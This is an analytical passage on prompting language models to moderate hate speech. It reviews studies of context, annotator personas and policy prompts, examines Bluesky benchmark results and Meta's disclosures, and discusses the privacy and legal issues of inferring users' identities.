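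During training, a classifier can learn to ignore parent comments that don't help, which may be why adding them mostly has small effects on trained classifiers. A prompted model doesn't get this training, and Haiku's labels reflected the whole exchange even though it was instructed to rate only the reply. If the gold labels were made without the conversation, a model that uses context well can be marked wrong. That can't account for Haiku's results, which were also poor against raters who had read the parent comments.

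One way to limit the damage is to add the parent comment only where it is likely to matter. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict, from a comment alone, how much its toxicity rating would change if people saw the context. The 250 comments they used it to pick from a collection of two million included clearly more context-sensitive ones than a random sample of 250. Also giving the model the parent comment did not improve its predictions, perhaps because a reply such as "NO!!" already shows that its meaning depends on something else.

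## Telling the model who is judging

The cues so far described the post, its author or the conversation around it. A prompt can also describe the person who is supposed to judge the post:

```
Suppose you are a gay man.
Is the following post hate speech? Answer Yes or No.
Post: "Look at all these queers taking over the park."
```

The prompts in this section describe the person judging the post and don't identify its author. Researchers call such a description a persona and use it to simulate annotators, because asking a model to answer as a member of a group is much cheaper than recruiting people from that group.

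Giving the model a persona changes neither what the post means nor which rule applies, so if a platform wants one rule for everyone, the persona should not change the label. If a researcher instead wants to predict how gay men would label the post, the label should change whenever gay men judge it differently from other people. Checking those predictions requires gold labels from gay men, but many persona experiments have only one majority label per post.

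### Identities and other people's verdicts

Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Personified*, ran an early and broad test. They put 86 English prompts, and 40 in other languages, to GPT-3.5 and FlanT5-XXL, using six datasets in five languages. For the personas they used CREHate, a set of English posts labelled by people in five countries. The human majority called 45% of the posts hateful. GPT-3.5 labelled a sample of 500:

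| Persona | Posts GPT-3.5 labelled hateful | Kappa with human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 46% | 0.57 |
| Woman | 54% | 0.52 |
| Non-binary person | 58% | 0.53 |
| White | 56% | 0.52 |
| Black | 64% | 0.50 |
| Irreligious | 43% | 0.54 |
| Liberal | 53% | 0.61 |
| Conservative | 47% | 0.48 |

The Black persona flagged 21 percentage points more posts than the irreligious one, so switching between them changed at least about 105 of the 500 labels. Agreement with the human majority varied much less. Kappa was 0.52 without a persona, and only the liberal persona scored far above that. The conservative persona flagged almost the same share of posts as people did but had the lowest kappa in the table, so it often flagged different posts than they did.

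Another version of the prompt included a verdict, as in "A man annotated the following statement as non-hateful". Whichever persona that sentence named, FlanT5 labelled at most 3% of the posts hateful. Invented vote counts had a similar effect on a different dataset. FlanT5 labelled 56% of those posts hateful with no votes in the prompt, 81% when all annotators had supposedly voted "hateful", and 11% when all had supposedly voted "non-hateful".

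On Hindi posts, GPT-3.5 followed the verdict of a lower-caste annotator more closely than that of an upper-caste one. It flagged 77% of posts when the prompt said a lower-caste person had called them hateful, and 1% when it said such a person had called them harmless. For an upper-caste person, the figures were 53% and 19%. The model was reacting to a reported verdict, which is different from imitating how lower-caste people judge.

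### Naming a country or a language

The country cue in the same study is "The following statement was made in Singapore", with the other four countries substituted in turn. The cue gives the post's origin, but Masud and colleagues scored the answers against annotators from that country. FlanT5's agreement with local annotators rose in all five countries, most in South Africa. GPT-3.5 stayed closer to annotators in the United States, Britain and Australia than to those in South Africa and Singapore. Where agreement rose, knowing the post's origin may have helped the model read a local expression correctly. That would justify the change in its answer, even if the model was not simulating a local annotator.

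Naming the post's language also raised GPT-3.5's kappa, from 0.24 to 0.37 for Hindi and from 0.58 to 0.66 for Arabic. This is odd, because the model can already see the language. Part of the gain may come from the scoring. Masud and colleagues multiplied kappa by the share of usable answers, so a cue could raise the score just by making the model give a usable "yes" or "no" more often.

### Sixteen personality types

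Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, tested personality instead of identity. They used the Myers–Briggs test, which sorts people into sixteen types by four either-or traits, such as thinking or feeling. Its scientific standing is weak, as the researchers acknowledge. They added a description of each type to the prompts of four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and ran the models at temperature 0. They also asked 293 people, mostly students and university staff, for their type and for labels on 20 tweets.

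Qwen2.5-7B gave the most extreme result, on 20,620 tweets that the original annotators had labelled either hateful or offensive. It was given two personas, ESFP and ENFP, which differ only in that ESFP attends to concrete facts (sensing) and ENFP to patterns (intuition). Its labels under the two personas differed on 63% of the tweets. Under ESFP, the model scored "yes" higher than "no" on every tweet and so called all of them hateful, which means the 63%, about 13,000 tweets, are those it called not hateful under ENFP.

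In the survey, people of the ESFP type labelled 67.5% of the 20 tweets hateful, and people of the ENFP type labelled more than 60%. This gap is in the same direction as the model's but is at most 7.5 points, and with an average of about 18 people per type, it could be due to chance. The comparison is rough because the survey used a small, hand-picked set of tweets, but a difference in tweets is unlikely to explain why the model's gap is eight times as large.

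The direction may be reversed for another trait. The five personas that flagged the most tweets were all "feeling" types, but "thinking" personas had higher scores for "yes" in all four models. Those "yes" scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the "thinking" personas may also have had higher scores for "no", which would leave the labels unchanged.

Accuracy varied with the persona, but the test sets make this hard to interpret. One set consisted of 365 posts that annotators in all five CREHate countries had called hateful, so a persona's accuracy there was just the share of posts it flagged. Yuan and colleagues also compared the personas only with each other and with the gold labels, so their results don't show how far any persona moved the labels from a neutral prompt.

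### Political personas

In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) started with a neutral prompt. They had six open models play each of 200,000 invented characters and answer the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. For each model, they kept the characters with the most extreme answers and had it label posts as each one.

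Giving models a persona hardly changed their accuracy on 10,000 posts about identity groups. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.780 without a persona and 0.783 on average with one. The share of posts it flagged ranged from 31.5% for the authoritarian right to 36.7% for the libertarian left, so at least 5% of labels depended on the persona's politics. However, the accuracy of one model that reads images fell from 0.64 to 0.57 on hateful memes.

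Larger effects appeared on 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups. All of them are hateful by the gold label, so the share flagged is also the recall:

| Group attacked | Llama 8B, left persona | Llama 8B, right persona | Llama 70B, left persona | Llama 70B, right persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66.4% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Left-wingers | 60.5% | 42.0% | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Right-wingers | 56.6% | 42.5% | 63.1% | 75.9% |
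| Republicans | 51.2% | 40.6% | 55.5% | 68.0% |

Civelli and colleagues compared the two sides with an odds ratio:

odds = share flagged / (1 − share flagged)

odds ratio = odds for left personas / odds for right personas

The 70B model flagged 61.2% of attacks on left-wingers with a left persona and 41.4% with a right one, which gives odds of 1.58 and 0.71 and a ratio of 2.23. For attacks on right-wingers, the odds were 1.71 and 3.15, a ratio of 0.54. If a persona only made the model stricter or more lenient in general, both ratios would fall on the same side of 1, as they do for the 8B model, where left personas flagged more attacks on everyone. In the 70B model, each persona instead flagged more attacks on its own side than the opposing persona did. Accuracy shifted accordingly, with right personas missing 59% of attacks on left-wingers and 24% of those on right-wingers.

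Personas on the same side also agreed with each other more than with their opponents. On the political posts, the 70B model's kappa was 0.58 between personas on the same side and 0.41 between personas on opposite sides. Two personas on the same side labelled roughly 20% of the posts differently, and two opponents roughly 29%, so most of the disagreement between opponents would have arisen even if they had been on the same side.

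One reason may be that many of the characters have no obvious politics. The libertarian-left examples include a sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball, and the libertarian-right examples include a fuel broker competing for clients. The prompt also told the model to reflect the character's "likely values, biases, worldview and sensitivity level". A model following that instruction should produce partisan labels, so they are poor evidence that the model is partisan without the instruction.

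Political personas change newer models' labels too. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026), Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues gave 21 personas to three models, which sorted 500 posts into normal, offensive and hateful. In all three models, agreement was lowest among the personas defined by political views, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.57 for Mistral Medium and 0.52 for Qwen3-32B. Every persona made Qwen3 less accurate than no persona, while most made Mistral more accurate.

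The right-wing persona was much more accurate than the left-wing one in Mistral and GPT-OSS. All three models tended to overstate how severe a post was, and the right-wing persona flagged less, which brought its labels closer to the gold labels. The same persona would probably do worse in a model that flags too little.

### Persona labels beside real people's labels

Communities disagree about hate speech, so a persona may recover a view that is missing from the majority label. Or it may activate a stereotyped reaction that few of the group's members share. Determining which explains these results requires labels from the people the persona is supposed to represent.

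Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, made that comparison for 23 open models. One of their tasks was to rate how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were, on a five-point scale that they converted to run from 0 to 1. They had ratings from 251 people whose gender, age, race and education they knew. This is offensiveness and not hate speech, but it is a close relative. The table shows how far each group's average rating was from everyone's, and how far the matching persona moved the instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests as chatbots are:

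| Group | Real difference from the overall average | Shift caused by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The results support both readings. The Black and White personas moved the ratings in the right direction but overshot by about half. Women rated the comments almost exactly as everyone else did, but models given a female persona responded as if women were more easily offended.

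The personas moved the models' ratings in the right direction but didn't make the models better stand-ins. Occhipinti and colleagues also scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the spread of a model's ratings matched the spread of each group's ratings. On offensiveness, the Black persona lowered the match with Black annotators by 0.074, and the Woman persona lowered it with women by 0.035. The more a persona raised a model's ratings, the more it lowered the match, so the personas seem to have pushed up ratings that were already high enough.

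Base models, which have no instruction training, matched every group's ratings better when given a persona. Without one, they overrated offensiveness, and most personas lowered their ratings. The Black persona raised them, but by only 0.005, a tenth of the real difference. Much of the improvement therefore looks like a general correction rather than knowledge of what each group thinks.

An average can hide disagreement within a group. One comment in the data criticises, with some swearing, old politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. Of the four women who rated it, two chose "not offensive at all", one chose the middle of the scale and one chose "very offensive". Llama 70B, told to answer as a woman, put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", leaving little for the other views. The in-group annotators who judged reclaimed slurs were similarly divided, so a single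 answer per group would misrepresent them too.

Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024) found a similar result for hate speech in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*. Using 135,556 labels from 8,472 people, they compared how people with and without a given attribute, such as being a woman or a conservative, labeled the same posts. They then made the same comparison for models given personas. The models had biases, but these differed significantly from those of the people they were imitating.

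Political personas may shift a model's labels in the wrong direction. In Civelli and colleagues' experiment, the libertarian-left personas flagged the most posts about identity groups. But *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports that among people labelling US election posts, those further to the right were more likely to choose "hate speech". The correlation was weak (0.14) and the posts were different, so this is only a reason for doubt.

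Some results favour personas. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, told five open models about the annotator whose toxicity rating they had to predict. Including a few attributes improved agreement with the annotators for four of the models. Mistral's weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave the annotator's LGBTQ status and political affiliation. But eight attributes make 255 possible combinations, and the best of them would probably beat the baseline somewhat by luck alone. Listing all eight attributes was never the best option, and on offensiveness, most models did best with none.

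*When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) shows that information about annotators' demographics is useful to models trained on labelled data. Under favourable conditions, adding the annotators' real demographics raised a trained model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random hateful post above a random harmless one, from 0.647 to 0.660. Shuffling the demographics among annotators lowered it to 0.645. The benefit was largest on posts that people disagreed about.

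Zero-shot models mostly did worse when given the same information. Cai and Zafarani added the annotator's demographics to the prompts of three small models on two datasets, one for hate speech and one for offensiveness. AUC fell in five of the six comparisons, by up to 8 points. Unlike a trained model, a zero-shot model can't learn from examples how a group's labels differ, so it has to rely on what it already associates with the group's name.

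## Using prompted models as moderators

A platform that wants one rule for everyone needs the model to apply the platform's own rules rather than adopt a persona. The simplest way to do this is with a policy prompt, which gives the model the rules along with the post. Konstantina Palla and colleagues named the practice in their 2025 paper *Policy-as-prompt*. The main advantage of a policy prompt is that changing the rules only requires editing the text, while a trained classifier may need a new set of labelled posts.

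Perspective, the best-known classifier of the older kind, will stop working after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw, the part of Google that runs Perspective, will not help users move to another tool. It says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and fewer people now need a separate service for this.

Policy prompts can be long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words in the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, 9,412 in X's, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's. A model can receive all of Meta's policy with every post, while a human reviewer judging hundreds of posts a day can't keep that much text in mind.

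### What the platforms disclose

In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Meta did not call these systems language models, though the Oversight Board does. In June, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that AI already handled half of Meta's content review and that the company wanted to raise that share to 90% by the end of the year.

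It is harder to establish whether these systems judge hate speech. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) lists early results for scams, sexual solicitation and celebrity impersonation, but none for hate speech. If AI takes over nine tenths of all review, it will almost certainly review hate speech too, but Meta has not published an error rate for hate speech. Majumdar and colleagues report that on Bluesky, software from a company called Hive labels sexual and violent images, while human moderators decide which posts are intolerant, rude or threatening.

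Outside scrutiny has only begun. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) describes a public consultation that the Oversight Board opened on 1 October 2026. The Board asks how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a system should pass a post to a person, how models can use context without being biased or making things up, and how outsiders should test them. The Board has had confidential early access to Meta's new system, so its report may contain the first independent evidence about that system.

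CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, warned that coded language, humour and disclaimers can make a hateful post look harmless. One of its examples is an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz. The caption combines the number six million with a juice-box emoji, because "juice" sounds like "Jews".

### Bluesky's rules in a prompt

The most realistic public test of policy prompts is ModerationBench, which Majumdar and colleagues built from 4,000 Bluesky posts in September 2026. It has four sets of 1,000 posts:

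- random posts from March to December 2025
- posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled
- unlabelled posts that closely resemble the labelled ones
- posts by verified organisations such as newspapers and universities, which should be harmless

Two of the researchers judged every post by Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled the remaining disagreements. The researchers then gave the models four versions of the policy. The shortest contained only the labels with a one-sentence description of each (242 words). Another added the reasons behind the policy, taken from Bluesky's community guidelines (1,574 words). A third version instead added detailed rules on what each label covers and excludes (1,198 words), and the longest included everything. The researchers turned off random sampling for all the models except the two commercial ones, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, which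 ran with their default settings.

Detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Many of the rules are exceptions, such as those permitting harsh political criticism or crude language aimed at a situation rather than a person. The drop in flagged posts is consistent with Wang and Song's suspicion that models follow a definition's exclusions more strictly than its inclusions.

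With the whole policy in the prompt, Gemini reached an F1 of 0.60 on the random posts, against 0.22 for Bluesky's own service. The numbers of posts behind these scores are small. Majumdar and colleagues report that 2.7% of the random posts were unsafe in one place and 2.4% in another, and only 24 unsafe posts in 1,000 fit their recall figures. With 24, precision and recall give these counts:

| System | Posts flagged | Correct flags | Harmless posts flagged | Unsafe posts missed | F1 |
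|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29 | 16 | 13 | 8 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 38 | 16 | 22 | 8 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 | 34 | 15 | 19 | 9 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45 | 14 | 31 | 10 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's service | 3 | 3 | 0 | 21 | 0.22 |

Gemini caught 13 more unsafe posts than Bluesky's service and wrongly flagged 13 harmless ones. Its measured recall was 0.67, but with so few posts, the true value could plausibly be between 0.47 and 0.82. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion posts from those ten months. At thirteen false flags per thousand posts, Gemini would wrongly flag almost 15 million of them, more than all 11.9 million labels that Bluesky's service applied. F1 doesn't reflect this because it ignores true negatives.

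Some of the 13 may be defensible. The two researchers initially disagreed on 31 of the random posts, more than they finally judged unsafe.

All four models had an F1 score of 0.92 on the posts that Bluesky had already labelled, but people judged 83.7% of those posts unsafe, so a program that flagged every one would score 0.91. The similar posts that Bluesky had not labelled are a better test. People judged 35% of them unsafe, and the models found 84% to 88% of these unsafe posts with a precision of 0.72 to 0.80. Bluesky's service had missed all of them, but only because the researchers chose posts without a label.

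Guard models did worse than related general-purpose models on the random posts, though generally not on reclaimed slurs. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.14 on the random posts with its own safety policy and 0.24 with Bluesky's, while Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model it is based on, scored 0.44. Shieldstral, a small guard model trained to accept any policy, flagged 34% of the random posts. This may be partly because the researchers asked it ten separate questions about each post, one per label, and counted a single "yes" as a flag. Ten independent questions, each with a 4% false-alarm rate, would together flag about a third of harmless posts.

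### Why 95% stability is not reassuring

Majumdar and colleagues tested whether models labeled the same random posts differently as the policy text in the prompt grew longer. Gemma 4 gave 95% of the posts the same verdict, safe or unsafe, under every version of the prompt, and Qwen3.5 did so for 96%. The researchers conclude that the models' predictions are largely stable.

In a sample of 1,000 posts, however, stability rates of 95% and 96% mean that about 50 and 40 labels depended on the prompt, while people judged only 24 or 27 posts unsafe. Almost all the others were harmless posts that no sensible system would flag. A program that labeled every post safe would be 100% stable and about 97% accurate, but it would miss every unsafe post.

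A fairer measure leaves out the posts that a model never flagged. Among those it flagged at least once, the share whose label depended on the prompt is

prompt-dependent share = changed / (changed + always flagged)

The paper does not give the number of posts that Gemma 4 always flagged, but it can't exceed 38, the number flagged under the full policy. Therefore, of the posts Gemma 4 ever flagged, at least 50 / (50 + 38), or 57%, were flagged or not depending on how much of the policy it received. For Qwen3.5, the share is at least 40 / (40 + 34), or 54%. The percentages used in these calculations are rounded, but the share is more than half for both models.

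Many of these changes are warranted, since the added text contains rules that the short prompt lacked, and accuracy improved. We can't tell from the stability figure how many are warranted. The figure also doesn't cover reformatting, which by itself changed many labels in Reiter and colleagues' experiment.

### Hate speech within the benchmark

Only one of the nine labels, "intolerance", corresponds to hate speech, and four concern sexual content or nudity. Majumdar and colleagues don't report a separate score for intolerance, so the result on hate could be much better or worse than the F1 of 0.60.

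There are reasons to expect the model to perform worse. Intolerance, rudeness and threats caused most of the disagreements between the human annotators. Bluesky also doesn't publish the rules its moderators use for these three labels, so the researchers could add only short notes. They told the model to consider cultural context and intent when judging intolerance, but gave it only the post, so it had to infer both from the text and images.

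Models given the same policy also applied different rules to the same post. When a post called Israel a terrorist state that should be wiped off the earth, Gemma labelled it a threat and Qwen labelled it intolerant. Gemma called a post that insulted Christ in crude sexual terms intolerant, while Qwen called it merely rude. A post in favour of punching Nazis was a threat to Gemma and a permissible political opinion to Qwen. Two of the researchers reviewed such disagreements and chose the better decision in each, but their agreement with each other was low (kappa = 0.27). So the policy doesn't settle these cases, and even a model that understood the text perfectly could choose either label.

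### Where speaker and intent cues would come from

Experimenters can simply write "The author of the post is a gay man". A platform has to get that information from somewhere:

| Source | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Identity, if the author states it | Often blank, and easy to falsify |
| Earlier posts | How the author usually uses a word | The model may judge the person instead of the post |
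| Thread | Whom the post answers | Made Haiku's toxicity labels less accurate |
| Author's own statement | What the author meant | Usually comes after removal, and may be untrue |

User profiles seem the most convenient source of context about a speaker. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, used them in the MultiPRIDE competition, where entrants had to identify whether a tweet uses an LGBTQ-related term in a reclaimed way. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 read each tweet with its author's biography and judge whether together they suggested that the author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community or stood in solidarity with it. They then trained a small model to reproduce these judgements and combined it with a second model trained to recognise reclaimed uses.

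The extra model did not improve performance. Macro-F1 on the development data was 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a single model, and neither difference was statistically significant. The single model also received the biography, so the result shows only that adding an explicit guess about the author's identity did not help, not that biographies are useless.

One possible reason is that most of the tweets DeepSeek marked as affiliated with the LGBTQ+ community did not use a term in a reclaimed way. It marked 430 of the 1,086 Italian tweets as affiliated, but only 207 of the 1,086 contained a reclaimed use, so more than half of the affiliated tweets did not reclaim anything even if affiliated authors wrote all 207. In Spanish, at most 133 of the 362 affiliated tweets contained a reclaimed use. Many of the others may be neutral, since the dataset puts neutral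 and hostile uses in one category. Still, a rule that treated every slur from an LGBTQ+ author as reclaimed would be wrong more often than right on these tweets.

Inferring a speaker's identity can also be circular. One of the reclaimed Spanish tweets says that its author woke up more "marica" (a slur for gay men) than ever. The biography lists only a profession, architect, and a Colombian city, so any clue to identity must come from the tweet, and mostly from the slur itself. A system that infers group membership from how someone uses a slur, and then excuses the slur because of that membership, uses no information beyond the text. Tedeschini and Fasulo found that their identity model did worse when it read only the biography.

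### The cost of guessing who someone is

Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge the risks of stereotyping and of violating privacy and consent. They used the guesses only to train a model and reported no results about individuals. A moderation system would have to apply such a guess to a particular person's post, and would probably store the guess. The company would then hold a list of users it believes to be gay, including some who had never told anyone. That list could leak, or a government that punishes homosexuality could demand it.

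A list of group members compiled by a classifier would include many people by mistake. The Italian identity model agreed with DeepSeek's labels 75% of the time, and nobody asked the people who wrote the texts whether those labels were right. If a classifier is right about 75% of members and 75% of non-members, and 5% of a platform's users are members, then for every 1,000 users it would correctly list 37 or 38 members and wrongly list about 237 others. About 86% of the people on the list wouldn't belong to the group.

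The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts such lists. Article 9 bans the processing of data about a person's sexual orientation, ethnic origin or religion, with exceptions such as explicit consent and information the person has manifestly made public. In 2022 the Court of Justice extended the protection to data that reveal sexual orientation only indirectly. The exception for public information may cover a biography that states "gay man", but it probably doesn't cover a guess based on pronouns and writing style.

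Relying on what people say about themselves avoids guessing who they are, but it encourages lying. Anyone can add "gay" to a profile in a few seconds, and people who want to post slurs unpunished have the strongest motive to do it. In the experiment by Dorn and colleagues, Mistral missed more harmful posts when the prompt identified the author as in-group. A false identification would have the same effect.

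A policy prompt can limit the damage by telling the model to consider the author's stated identity only where the wording allows both a hostile and a friendly reading, and never to excuse a threat or a demeaning statement because of it. A platform could also wait until an appeal to consider identity, when the author could volunteer it and the reviewer would weigh it against one post. The Berlin user whom Meta censored for describing themselves could have explained in a sentence that they were doing so. But relying on appeals puts the burden on people whose posts broke no rule, and it doesn't help those who don't appeal.

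Platforms must also decide what a model should assume when the prompt contains no information about the speaker. The model should not treat the speaker as an outsider by default, as Perspective in effect did with every use of the n-word.

### What European law requires

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms that remove or restrict a user's post to give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts the platform relied on, any use it made of automated tools, which law or clause of its terms the post violated and why, and how the user can challenge the decision.

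A model with a policy prompt can easily write an explanation of its decision, but the explanation may not be true. Majumdar and colleagues had models decide first and then quote the clauses that supported the decision. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 each left about half of the policy's 177 rules uncited. Like the phrase "personal dislike" in Hy4's output, a clause quoted afterwards may not explain the label, and a user who appeals would then be arguing against the wrong reason.

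Speaker cues make the duty more awkward. If a platform flags a slur because it has inferred that the author is straight, that inference is arguably one of the facts it relied on, so the platform would have to disclose it to the author in the notice.

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, apart from small ones, to let users contest a decision free of charge for at least six months, and to reverse it if the complaint is well founded. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and platforms may not decide them solely by automated means, so having a second model check the first is not enough. The Act leaves room for argument about how closely a person must look at each case, since staff can supervise decisions without making each one themselves.

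Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported in July that users wrongly banned from Facebook or Instagram can often appeal only to more AI. Meta maintains that people make the final decision on appeals when it disables an account, but in the same document it makes no such promise for individual posts.

The Act also requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these down by official EU language, but they don't have to break them down by the group that posts come from or are about.

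### A test before deployment

Meta says that it compares a new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the system only once it consistently outperforms the current methods. This is sensible, but overall performance can hide a bias. Yue and Vance had Haiku and Gemma 3 flag the same number of comments as people did. Haiku agreed with people better (kappa 0.31 against 0.26), but its labels still showed the false rise in toxicity. In Gemma's labels, toxicity fell slightly with each level of replies, as it did in the human labels. They also proved that even a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 could produce labels that show a clear rise or fall.

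The figures platforms publish can be just as hard to interpret. Meta states in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted in a quarter, but 0.1% of 100 billion items is 100 million. The share of removals that were wrong and the share of each group's harmless posts that Meta removed would be more informative.

A better test would run every post through the model in four versions:

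1. no information about the author
2. a neutral sentence, such as "The author of the post has an account here"
3. a sentence that places the author in the group concerned, such as "The author of the post is a gay man"
4. the same sentence with another group, such as "The author of the post is a straight man"

Running the first version twice shows how many labels change by chance. Human reviewers also label each version and see the same sentence as the model. The model's label should change between versions 3 and 4 only where theirs does.

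The neutral sentence, a control that Malik and colleagues lacked, is the baseline for measuring a cue:

effect of the cue on false positives = false positive rate with the cue − false positive rate with the neutral sentence

effect of the cue on false negatives = false negative rate with the cue − false negative rate with the neutral sentence

Here are invented results for 400 posts whose correct label does not depend on the author, 300 of them harmless and 100 hateful:

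| Version | Harmless posts flagged | Hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 15 (5%) | 20 (20%) |
| Neutral sentence | 21 (7%) | 20 (20%) |
| Gay man | 36 (12%) | 28 (28%) |
| Straight man | 21 (7%) | 19 (19%) |

Naming a gay author raises the false-positive rate by 5 points. The difference from the first row is 7 points, but 2 of those come from adding a sentence of any kind. Naming a gay author also makes the model miss 8 more of every 100 hateful posts. Because the model flags more harmless posts by gay men but fewer hateful ones, the total flagged rises only from 101 posts in 400 to 108. A platform that looked only at that total would see much less than the full problem.

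Small differences in the false positive rate matter a great deal because violations are rare:

precision = (share of violating posts × recall) / (share of violating posts × recall + share of harmless posts × false positive rate)

Gemini's results on the random Bluesky posts correspond to 2.4% violating posts, a recall of 0.67 and a false positive rate of 1.3%, which gives a precision of 0.55. If the false positive rate were 3% for posts in one dialect and everything else stayed the same, precision for that dialect would be 0.35, so nearly two thirds of the flagged posts in that dialect would be harmless.

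Testing each group separately takes many posts. To estimate a miss rate of about 30% to within 5 points, a platform needs about 320 hateful posts per group. If 2.4% of posts were hateful, finding 320 would mean labeling more than 13,000 random posts, and the real share is lower because the 2.4% figure includes pornography. The platform therefore has to add extra posts that are likely to be hateful and then weight the results to match their real share.

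Yue and Vance offer a method for this. The model labels everything, people label a sample that the researchers draw with known probabilities, and the human labels correct the model's:

estimated hateful posts = posts the model flagged + Σ (human label − model label) / probability of being sampled

The sum runs over the sampled posts, and a label is 1 for hateful and 0 for harmless. Suppose a model flags 300 of 10,000 posts. People check 100 of the flagged posts and find 45 harmless, then check 400 of the 9,700 unflagged posts and find 4 hateful. Each flagged post in the sample represents 3 posts and each unflagged one represents about 24, so the estimate is 300 − 45 × 3 + 4 × 24.25, or 262 hateful posts. The model caught about 165 of them and missed about 97, a miss rate of 37%.

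Most of the uncertainty comes from having found only 4 missed posts. The true number of misses could easily be between about 40 and 250, which puts the miss rate between 19% and 60%. It is therefore more useful for people to check unflagged posts that the model labeled with low confidence than a random sample of all unflagged posts. Yue and Vance likewise use the model's scores to choose which comments people should label. With a thousand human labels, they could rule out the false rise in Haiku's labels.

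A platform shouldn't collect data on its users' identities, but it can still measure errors by the speaker's group if it asks volunteers from each group to contribute posts and state their identity for the test alone. The volunteers will not represent everyone in their group, but the platform will not have to guess their identity. Measuring errors by the group a post is about requires no personal data, because the text usually names that group.

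The test set also needs hateful posts with context that falsely suggests harmless intent, such as an attack on gay people from an account whose biography reads "proud gay man". A model that lets these posts through should not receive the biography. Refusals should be counted separately, because if the software records them as "harmless", some of the worst posts will stay up. Gemini declined to judge up to 0.7% of the posts that Bluesky had already labelled.
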